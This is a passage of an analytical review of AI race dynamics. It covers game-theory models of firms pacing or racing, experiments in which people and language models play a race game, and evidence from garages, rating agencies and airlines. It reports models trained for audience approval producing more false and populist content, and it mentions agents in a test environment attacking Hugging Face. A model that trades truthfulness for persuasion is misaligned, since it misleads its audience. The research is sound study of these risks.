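At 1%, a promise to pace would not hold. A firm that starts level with its rival can always secure at least the racing value by racing, because the rival can never get ahead of it. At 4%, a firm gains nothing by breaking away from joint pacing. Its rival notices at once and races too, so the firm that broke away ends up with 10.0 instead of 12.5.

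Joint racing can also continue at 4%, even though both firms would prefer to pace. When the firms are level, neither can reduce the risk by slowing down alone, because the other still pushes the frontier forward. A leader can reduce it by slowing down, but only until a rival that never slows catches up. In one of the paper's numerical examples, which uses different parameters, slowing down against such a rival is worth 0.3396 to the leader, while continuing to race is worth 0.3448. Above the upper cutoff for risk, even a brief period of safety is worth more to a leader than the ground it loses, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

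Company leaders have described something like the middle case. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei said he would prefer that too. Such statements are easy to make, and a company that would rather race has good reason to make them too.

The cutoffs are based on profits, so they can be far from what the public would choose. If racing carries a 1% risk of disaster each year, the chance of disaster over ten years is about 10%. Both firms in the example would still race, even if each trusted the other completely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which builds on this work, separates the pressure to race into discounting, the harm that a firm's risk does to others, and the contest between firms. Better information about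 rivals mainly addresses the contest.

### Starting late, rising risk and taking turns

Firms well above the threshold may race even when they would have paced from a safer position. With the same numbers and a 4% risk, two evenly matched firms prefer to pause only if safety will catch up within about four and a half years. If it would take longer, they race, because pausing would lose them too much growth while still leaving them exposed to the risk. An agreement could therefore become harder to reach the longer companies put it off.

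If risk rises with distance, racing becomes more dangerous as it goes on. Fudenberg and Koh therefore replace λ0 in both cutoffs with an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to a firm. Firms that care more about the future then have more reason to pace, whereas under flat risk the discount rate does not affect the cutoffs. Faster safety progress also favours pacing, but when risk starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

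The firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks away. This threat works in the middle range, where racing is a credible response. But the paper shows that if a firm's own development raises its profit fast enough, two cooperating firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Cooperation that benefits both firms may therefore still endanger the public.

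### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. In practice, developers use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals learn about the model only at deployment. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

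Below the lower cutoff, pacing remains impossible at any lag. Between the cutoffs, when the risk is capped, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible at any lag because a firm is better off on the threshold even if its rival never retaliates. Joint racing also remains possible at any lag, however high the risk, under the weaker definition of equilibrium used in this part of the paper.

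The longest lag that allows pacing depends heavily on how much business the firms take from each other. With the numbers above and a 4% risk, the paper's formula gives about twelve and a half years, which would make secrecy almost harmless. If α = 1 and β = 0.96 instead, the difference between them is still 0.04, so pacing together and racing together are each worth the same as before. But a lead is worth much more, because most of the leader's gain comes at its rival's expense, and the longest lag falls to just under six months. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so the second set of numbers is probably closer to the AI market.

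Outside evaluators with access to unreleased AI systems, such as the evaluators Anthropic has invited in, could shorten the lag. The model may even understate how much this access benefits the public. It assumes that a system poses no risk until deployment, but the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in a test environment.

### When information helps and when it hurts

This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and his co-authors that teams take more risks when they know about capabilities, but teams can use that information differently in the two settings. In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can use what it knows to decide how much safety to give up, but it can't punish a rival for racing. In a continuing rivalry, a firm that sees its competitor speed up can speed up too, and expecting that response discourages the competitor from speeding up.

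Better monitoring doesn't always help in a continuing rivalry either. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop at full speed until they choose to stop permanently. If each sees the other stop immediately and both know the other is rational, they always stop by a certain point, because the first to stop knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. If they learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster becomes self-enforcing.

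The paper then lets each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. Slightly faster monitoring can do harm in this middle range, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Even faster monitoring makes stopping stable again.

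Showing whether companies keep their agreements is therefore more useful for restraint than showing how they rank. Public test scores reveal rank but little about unreleased models. An evaluator could confirm that a company had kept to an agreed pace without publishing its exact rank. That confirmation would probably still reveal something about the company's rank, especially if the agreed pace depended on capability.

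### More firms, and safety that firms can speed up

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models only two firms, and a third could upset their restraint. If the two leaders slowed to half speed while a developer four months behind continued at full speed, it would catch up in eight months. The leaders could accept this if they expected it to slow down too once it caught up, but they would have much less reason to slow down if they expected it to continue at full speed. In practice, the follower might take longer to catch up because it would have fewer new ideas to copy from the leaders.

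Other models differ on how much the number of competitors matters. The stopping point in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms, provided that they all observe one another immediately and all know that the others are rational. In the model by Han and colleagues, adding teams widens the range of risks in which unsafe conduct spreads against everyone's interest, because one unsafe team is enough to win the race. The conditions in *Racing to Ruin* are hard to meet when the competitors include open-weight developers and companies in rival countries.

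The model treats the rate of safety progress, g, as fixed, but firms could fund research to raise it. In the flat-risk example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the value of pacing from 12.5 to about 13.2 for each firm. A firm that paid for the research alone would get only half of the combined gain, so it might refuse to fund work that was worthwhile for the pair. Sharing the cost would make refusal less likely. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races, and gives shared safety benchmarks and joint testing as examples of cooperation between developers.

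Pacing also gives firms a commercial reason to fund safety research, because they can grow only as fast as the threshold moves. Two racing firms have no such reason under flat risk, because they stay above the threshold however fast it moves, so speeding it up would not increase their profits. A company might therefore invest more in safety once it believed that an agreement to pace would last. However, some safety research may require more capable models, in which case slowing development would also slow safety progress.

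Tan makes the same two simplifications in his model of a single race and suggests letting players choose how much to spend on safety research. His preliminary analysis indicates that unequal spending would leave the more careful player more confident in its own system, and so more eager to deploy first.

The two-firm model also assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. Nobody can measure it for real AI systems, and developers disagree about how dangerous their models are. A company that believes it is below the threshold will seem to be cheating to a rival that puts the threshold lower. If the rival has threatened to race forever after any breach, this disagreement could start the race both wanted to avoid.

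## Experiments with people and language models under competition

Models of a race depend on assumptions about how competitors respond to one another. For example, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can last because each firm would respond to a rival's sprint with its own. Experiments can test whether people behave this way. They can also change one condition at random while holding the rest fixed, which nobody can do with the AI industry.

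### A race for a £2 prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the AI case. The researchers recruited paid participants through the website Prolific and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice.

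A race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round, and after each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Each round also paid a few points:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Participant chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

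Unsafe development therefore earned 1.4 points more per round, whatever the rival did. But the winner could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen it half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers faced no such risk and kept their points from the rounds.

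Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting data so that they could not pick whichever result looked best afterwards. They expected participants to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a participant's general taste for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, participants made the unsafe choice 56.4% of the time at a maximum risk of 90% and 55.8% of the time at 60%, and their results on the gambling task did not predict unsafe choices.

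The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time, which suggests that people respond to a large enough difference in risk. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference in unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant.

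One reason for the weak response may be that a little unsafe play raises a player's average score at every risk level. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a single unsafe move is enough to win by half a step against a rival who always plays safe. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player scores about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for each player when both stay safe and tie. In the 60% group, the average is about 103. But a player who is unsafe in every round against a safe rival averages about 49 points in the 60% group and only 12 in the 90% group.

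### The rival's last move

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data from 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for factors that did correlate with unsafe choices. Such exploratory findings are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, among participants who had just played safe themselves, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times higher if the rival had just played unsafe (coefficient 0.607). A participant with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe after a rival's safe move would have roughly a 65% chance after an unsafe one. For participants who had just played unsafe, the coefficients add up to odds about 2.7 times higher.

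The size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical method. The preregistered regression, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, gives a coefficient of only 0.282, or odds about 1.3 times higher, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). This smaller estimate could be more accurate if some pairs contained two reckless people. It could also be too low, because two strangers who copy each other end up with similar levels of unsafe play, and the regression may count their copying as a fixed feature of the pair.

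The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step a participant was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing unsafe. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the participant's first-round choice. After a participant's own unsafe move, the pattern disappears or slightly reverses. Position has no significant effect in a simpler analysis that averages over all these situations.

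In this game, a participant's position is also hard to separate from their past choices. A participant can get ahead only by choosing unsafe more often than the rival, and each extra unsafe move adds half a step to the lead. Whoever is ahead is therefore usually someone who likes unsafe moves, which could hide a real tendency for people to take more risks when they fall behind.

### Why this race cannot measure competition

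Every participant had a rival and a chance at the same prize. The experiment varied the risk but not the competition, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play competition caused. Some of it would probably have happened anyway, since unsafe development paid more in every round. To measure the effect of competition, the researchers would have needed a comparison group with the same risk and payments but no rival. Participants in that group could, for example, have earned the prize by reaching a fixed number of steps.

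The rival's last move depended on everything both players had done before, rather than varying at random. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the association as cause and effect. An experiment could avoid this problem by pairing people with a computer that followed a random script.

People often copy a rival's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments too, according to the paper, so this behavior isn't specific to races. It is partly good for safety, because participants in the race experiment were more likely to play safe after a rival had done so. Restraint in a continuing rivalry depends on this kind of response, but also on each side seeing what the other has done. In this experiment, the software showed every move immediately.

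### Forty-five experiments that did vary competition

*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) compares people who competed with people who did not, a comparison that the race lacks, though the study was not about AI. Forty-five research teams each designed an online experiment with one competing group and one non-competing group, and chose their own measure of moral behaviour. Twenty-three teams looked at cheating or deception, nine at gifts to charity, nine at generosity to other participants and four at something else. The organisers then randomly assigned 18,123 people across all the designs and groups. They counted every result, so journals' tendency to publish only striking findings doesn't bias the average.

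Competition made moral behaviour slightly worse. The average effect was −0.086 standard deviations when the organisers analysed every experiment in the same way, and −0.085 when they used each team's own analysis. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen person who had competed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who had not about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

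The differences between designs were larger than the average effect. Huber and colleagues estimate that, after removing chance variation, the standard deviation of the true effect across designs was 0.169, or 0.185 using the teams' own analyses. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would do no harm, or would improve behaviour, in about three designs out of ten. In the standardised analysis, four experiments gave strong evidence of harm and three gave weaker evidence of it, while one gave strong evidence of an improvement and another gave weaker evidence.

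A single experiment is therefore a poor guide to what competition does in general. This would be true of the AI race experiment even if it had included a group without rivals. Results seem to depend heavily on how an experiment sets up competition and measures conduct, but it is hard to say which features are responsible because no two teams modelled competition and morality in quite the same way. The quality of the designs doesn't explain the differences, since ratings by other teams accounted for almost none of the variation. However, the better-rated half of the designs, taken alone, gave no clear evidence of harm.

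The average may be small because competition affects only some competitors. In an article republished from The Conversation (2023), researchers describe a number-guessing contest after which the losers became more dishonest (by 0.34 standard deviations) and the winners did not change. That looks similar to the AI race, in which trailing participants may have taken more risks. But both findings are exploratory, and the researchers say that nobody has yet replicated theirs. The motives may also differ, because an unsafe move can help a trailing player catch up, while lying after a contest cannot change who won.

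In Polborn's earlier model, the least careful competitor sets the risk for everyone. A small average effect is therefore only partly reassuring, because the danger depends on how far competition pushes that one company, which none of these experiments tried to measure.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same two-player AI race game as the human participants, with the same payments and three levels of risk. Each model played against a copy of itself. The researchers collected 60 sequences of play from each model and compared them with the human data.

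The table shows how often each player chose the unsafe option in the first five rounds, and which fact about the game best predicted that player's choices from the second round on. The percentage in brackets is that fact's share of the total predictive weight of five facts: the rival's last move, the player's own last move, the gap in steps, the maximum risk and the round number.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor |
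| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in steps (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk (see below) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Gap in steps (33%) |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move (48%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk (35%) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move (34%) |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk (40%) |

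The right-hand column may be misleading. For people and the two GPT models, predictions from these facts were only slightly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. In the raw figures, the rival's last move has the largest share for this model, but the rival was a copy following the same policy, so its move only reflected the level of risk.

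The overall rates are also hard to compare with the human ones because each model played against a copy of itself. A player that starts safe and then imitates its rival will never make an unsafe move against its copy, but it could become reckless against an aggressive opponent. A low rate in this table may therefore be a poor measure of how cautious a model would be in a mixed market.

People's play varied much more than any one model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns and found human sequences in all of them, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but more than half of its sequences fitted none of the patterns.

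The models also differed in how they responded to risk. As the maximum risk rose from 10% to 60% and then 90%, Gemini-3-Flash's rate of unsafe play fell from 100% to 72% and then 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15%. People played unsafely in 64%, 56% and 56% of choices at these risk levels, far from the 99%, 98% and 2% predicted by Han's earlier theory of imitation when adapted to this game.

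Instructions had a stronger effect than most features of the game. In a separate experiment, the researchers told models to act for an executive whose attitude to risk was set at one of six levels. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to unsafe play. If a company let AI agents make such decisions, the attitude it wrote into their instructions could matter more than the state of the race.

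### Adding more companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races among three, four or five companies, using only the two GPT models, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of companies grew. The gap between GPT-5.4-nano's 84% with three companies and its 54% in the two-player race doesn't show that a third company makes a big difference, because the researchers didn't run a matching two-player version. Changing the number of companies also changed the payoffs. Under the game's formula, when everyone plays safe, each of three companies gains 0.33 points a round, but each of five loses 0.2. These results therefore can't settle theorists' disagreement over whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

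In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), as expected if falling behind encourages risk-taking. When instructed to take risks, it played unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because a company that often plays unsafe is more likely to reach the lead. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position.

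It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that was not among the seven in the main comparison. It correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race in only 22% of cases and calculated an expected payoff correctly in only 17%. Newer and larger models may do much better. For now, no single statement about how AI behaves under competition would fit all seven models, because they differ so much.

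### Training models to win an audience

Competition can also affect a model through its training, if a company rewards the model for whatever sells. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The researchers told them to stay truthful.

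For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model with two methods. One trained it to produce texts like the winning versions, and the other also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both versions. GPT-4o checked about a thousand new texts from each model, before and after training, for false claims and other harmful content.

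The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from training on winning texts alone, while the rise in deception comes from training that included comments. The abstract's election figures pair a gain from Llama with harms from Qwen. Only its social media figures come from one model trained in one way. The table below matches each gain with the harm from the same model and training method. "Extra wins" is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored when its texts competed with the untrained model's.

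| Task | Model | Trained on | Extra wins | False content before | False content after | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | Winners | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% |
| Sales | Qwen | Winners and comments | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales | Llama | Winners | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6% |
| Sales | Llama | Winners and comments | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
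| Elections | Qwen | Winners | 2.41 | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% |
| Elections | Qwen | Winners and comments | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Elections | Llama | Winners | 4.16 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Elections | Llama | Winners and comments | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media | Qwen | Winners | 5.44 | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139% |
| Social media | Qwen | Winners and comments | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
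| Social media | Llama | Winners | 2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% | −15% |
| Social media | Llama | Winners and comments | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

The relative changes look more dramatic than the absolute ones. Llama's 14% rise in misleading sales pitches, from 2.28% to 2.60%, amounts to about three more per thousand. Even this rise may be noise, because it comes entirely from one of the three times GPT-4o ran the check. In the other two runs, the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54%.

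Qwen's false social media posts are much stronger evidence. Their rate nearly tripled after training with comments, from 1.56–1.76% to 4.69–4.89% across three checks. In one post about a bombing, the trained model gave the death toll as 80, but the death toll in the news story was "at least 78".

Llama's false posts became less common after training, even though the trained model won more readers. Llama had started with far more false posts than Qwen, and after training with comments, roughly 5% of each model's posts were false. Perhaps the simulated readers tolerated a certain amount of invention and training moved both models towards that level, but two models are too few to tell.

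The training also increased populist language in campaign statements for both models. For Llama, it rose from 23.0% to 25.0% after training with comments. El and Zou count this as a harm because such language tends to oversimplify and divide, though some readers would regard it as ordinary campaigning. Encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts also rose, from 0.98% to 1.37% for the same model and method.

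Some of these results depend on how El and Zou described the audience. In the main experiment, each simulated person had a short biography. When the researchers instead used only facts such as age, education and income, misleading sales pitches still rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The trained models won at least as many extra choices from this second audience on average, so the amount of harmful content did not simply rise with the number of extra choices won.

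### How much falsehood contributed to the gains

El and Zou also checked whether real people preferred the trained model's sales pitches. People chose the pitch from Llama trained with comments over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which is very close to the 55.9% from simulated customers. The gain in persuasion therefore seems real, at least in this case.

But false claims can't explain most of the gain. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches as misleading. Even if those pitches had won all their comparisons instead of half, they would account for only 1.3 of the 5.9 percentage points by which the model's share of wins rose. The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts gives 2.4 of 7.5 points. Unless GPT-4o missed very many false claims, both models won more often mainly because they wrote more appealing text. In that case, a company could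 remove the false claims and keep most of the commercial benefit.

Qwen's sales pitches support the same conclusion. Training on winning pitches raised their rate of misleading claims by more than half. El and Zou describe their finding as competitive success at the expense of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to behave as people intend, but Qwen's pitches were almost no more successful after this training.

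GPT-4o may also have made mistakes, which matter when the rates are this low. El and Zou compared its labels with human labels on twenty texts for each kind of harm. For sales, GPT-4o flagged eight of the ten pitches that people had labeled misleading and none of the other ten. If it missed the same share of misleading pitches throughout, the true rate after training would be about 3.3% instead of 2.6%, still too low to explain most of the gain. Twenty texts are too few to show whether GPT-4o made more such mistakes with trained models than with untrained ones.

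The experiment tests the pressure to make money more directly than it tests rivalry. During training, the simulated audience compared two drafts from the same model, and a company with no rivals could train a model in the same way to sell more. The main comparison is also with a model without the extra training. A comparison with a model trained on randomly picked drafts would have shown how much of the harm came from rewarding popularity and how much from the extra training.

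A developer's rules can limit this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task because OpenAI did not allow training on election content. They found no similar restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### From volunteers to companies

Participants in the AI race experiment had no safety rule to break. Unsafe development was one of their two permitted moves, so choosing it was more like skipping an optional precaution than breaking a promise. The cheating experiments in the collection by Huber and colleagues come closer to rule-breaking, but participants who cheated broke a rule set by someone else. None of these experiments let people rewrite their own rules, as a frontier developer can.

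The setback in the race also hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas much of the harm from AI could fall on the public. Some participants might have been more careful if a stranger could have lost money instead, while others might have been less careful because the loss would not have been their own. We can't use the race to determine which reaction would prevail, or whether company leaders would accept risks to outsiders that they would refuse for themselves.

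The stakes and setting also differed from those of a frontier developer. Participants decided alone and anonymously, in a session of about twenty minutes, for a bonus of at most £5. A frontier developer has computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars and investors waiting for revenue, which probably create far more pressure than a £2 prize. It also has safety staff who can object, a reputation to protect and rivals it can talk to. Participants could not negotiate or sign an agreement, so the experiment leaves out some ways real competitors might escape a race.

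The response to a rival's last move is the finding most likely to carry over to AI companies, because people behave similarly in many repeated games and company leaders have publicly said that their restraint depends on that of others. The size of the response is unlikely to be the same, and the experiment does not show that a rival's early launch would multiply the odds of a rushed launch by 1.8 or any other particular number.

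El and Zou's results are easier to apply to real companies in one respect, since developers can use similar training methods on real products, and some have tuned chatbots on signals of what pleases users. But El and Zou chose the training goal themselves and did nothing to correct the side effects. A company would have to decide whether to look for false claims, and then whether to remove them if that reduced sales. The experiment left out these decisions, which pressure to make money would affect.

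A more informative experiment would put small teams in charge of a product and have each team publish a safety rule before starting. An outsider would bear part of the loss from any accident. The researchers would then tell some teams, chosen at random, that a rival had caught up. Comparing the two groups would show how much more often teams break their rule, or rewrite it, after hearing that news.

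## Studies of competition and rule-breaking in other industries

Garages, credit-rating agencies and airlines have faced the choice that the experiments imitated, but with real customers and licences at stake. Records of their tests, defaults and crashes go back years, and competition among them varied from place to place or grew over time. Researchers can therefore compare firms that had many rivals with similar firms that had few, which they can't do with only a handful of frontier AI developers. These comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment because researchers didn't randomly assign how many rivals each firm had.

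### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State licenses private garages to test cars for excess emissions and fixes the price of the test, so a garage can win customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. Repair work is worth far more to a garage than the test fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

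Bennett and colleagues analysed all 28 million computer-based tests that 11,423 garages carried out between 2007 and 2010, and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles. Because they couldn't see cheating directly, they looked for garages that passed more cars than expected from the cars' make, model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year.

Each extra rival garage raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Only about 7% of cars failed, so an extra rival turned roughly one failure in eighty into a pass. Over four years, the estimate implies at least 39,000 extra passes, equal to about 2% of the failures garages recorded. The first nearby rival probably had about three times the average effect.

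The best evidence that garages were cheating comes from a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's onboard computer, but this also resets several indicators, which are set again only after the car has been driven some distance. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, while newer cars could have only one, which made hiding a fault this way much harder. Each extra rival garage raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had practically no effect on the newer ones. Owners of older cars may also shop around more, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

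Another check supports the theory only in part. Some garages test only the vehicles of their own city government, university or utility, so they have no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues report that, as their theory predicts, these garages did not become more lenient when they had more neighbouring garages. But the estimates imply that each additional neighbour was associated with a pass rate about 0.8 percentage points lower, when competition should have made no difference. Something else about crowded areas seems to affect pass rates, and it could bias the main result in either direction. Bennett and colleagues say their results don't definitively establish cause and effect.

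New garages, which they describe as leading the race to the bottom, responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones. But new garages were stricter when they had no rivals nearby: their pass rate was almost one percentage point lower. On these figures, a new garage became more lenient than an established one only when it had at least five rivals within 0.2 miles, and few garages had that many.

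### A third credit-rating agency

A credit-rating agency grades companies and their bonds by how likely they are to repay. Investors once paid for the grades, but since the early 1970s agencies have earned most of their money from the companies they grade, which want high grades. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the business until a third, Fitch, expanded. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

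Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, could test how the two older agencies responded. They used data from 1995 to 2006 and looked for three signs of lower quality:

| Measure | Change as Fitch's share grew |
| --- | --- |
| Average company rating | Up 0.19 of a step for a 14-point rise in Fitch's share, as if one company in five had moved up one step |
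| Link between bond ratings and the interest rates investors demanded | About a third weaker when Fitch's share was high rather than low |
| Default rate of low-rated companies compared with high-rated ones, within three years | 7.7 times as high when Fitch's share was low, 2.2 times when it was high |

In the last two rows, "low" and "high" mean the 25th and 75th percentiles of Fitch's share, which were 13% and 31% in the default test.

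The default result matters most, because ratings are meant to predict default, but it is also the least robust. It rests on only 186 defaults, and the figures of 7.7 and 2.2 were calculated without controlling for the year, although Fitch's share rose over time and default rates vary from year to year. When Becker and Milbourn controlled for the year, the industry and each company's accounts, the predictive power of ratings still fell by almost two-thirds. In their most demanding test, the result was significant only at the 10% level.

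The rise in ratings is disputed. Later researchers corrected for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels. Becker and Milbourn had tried to deal with this kind of problem by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 share alone. That method gave a larger effect, but they warned readers not to rely on the effect's size.

Their preferred explanation is reputation. An agency that rates accurately earns trust, which brings future business. If it must share that business with another rival, it gains less from its reputation and is more tempted to please current customers. The usual alternative explanation, that companies shopped around for a friendly agency, doesn't fit well here because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated nearly all US corporate bonds whether or not the company paid.

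Competition can have the opposite effect when someone else pays. Becker and Milbourn cite Hong and Kacperczyk's finding that competition improved share analysts' forecasts. Investors who use these forecasts pay for them indirectly and find out fairly soon whether they were right, whereas a bond rating may take ten or twenty years to prove wrong. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study that found the quality of insurance companies' ratings improved when a second agency challenged a monopoly.

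### Airlines after deregulation

Airline customers, unlike drivers with an old car, don't want anyone to bend the safety rules. Even so, an airline short of money might delay maintenance or hire less experienced pilots. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. The average airline in her sample had only 1.3 accidents a year, so she used a statistical model suited to rare events:

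expected accidents = departures × exp(Xβ)

X includes the airline's operating margin (its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year, and factors such as its experience and the length of its flights. β measures how strongly each of these is related to accidents. The margin is from the previous year so that low profits caused by accidents aren't mistaken for a cause of them.

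Higher airline profits were associated with fewer accidents. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a later survey, reports that a rise in profit margin from 5% to 10% was associated with about 5% fewer accidents in the following year and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest for small and medium-sized airlines. Among the very largest, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents, meaning hazards that didn't end in serious damage or injury. But airlines report incidents themselves, and a careful airline may report more of them.

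Madsen's newer study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, found a more complicated link. Airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. Managers who can just reach a target may cut safety spending to get there, though Madsen doubts that they do so consciously. If so, safety is most at risk when a company might narrowly miss its target, and a company in deep trouble may be more careful.

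Airlines are also the clearest case of competition increasing without the decline in safety that critics expected. In 1978, the United States lifted economic regulations on the industry, which let airlines compete on price and new airlines enter. According to Rose's survey, the accident rate per million flights was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. A passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

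Much of this improvement would probably have happened without deregulation, because the accident rate had been falling since the 1950s and stayed on trend. The causes of accidents are more informative. Equipment failures caused a smaller share of accidents after deregulation, whereas their share should have grown if airlines had saved money on maintenance. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%, while all accidents fell by 54%. One study of jet engines found that airlines left more time between workshop visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down, so some of the maintenance that competition removed may have been unnecessary.

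Passengers' risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 870,000 on new airlines, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. The size of this gap is uncertain because only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, in one crash each.

These results are compatible with Rose's link between profits and accidents. A fall of five percentage points in an airline's margin would raise its accident rate by only about 5%, which would be hard to detect while better technology was halving the rate for all airlines. Rose wrote that her 1990 findings don't support an argument for or against deregulation. Similarly, a falling rate of AI incidents wouldn't prove that competition is harmless, since the rate might have fallen faster without it.

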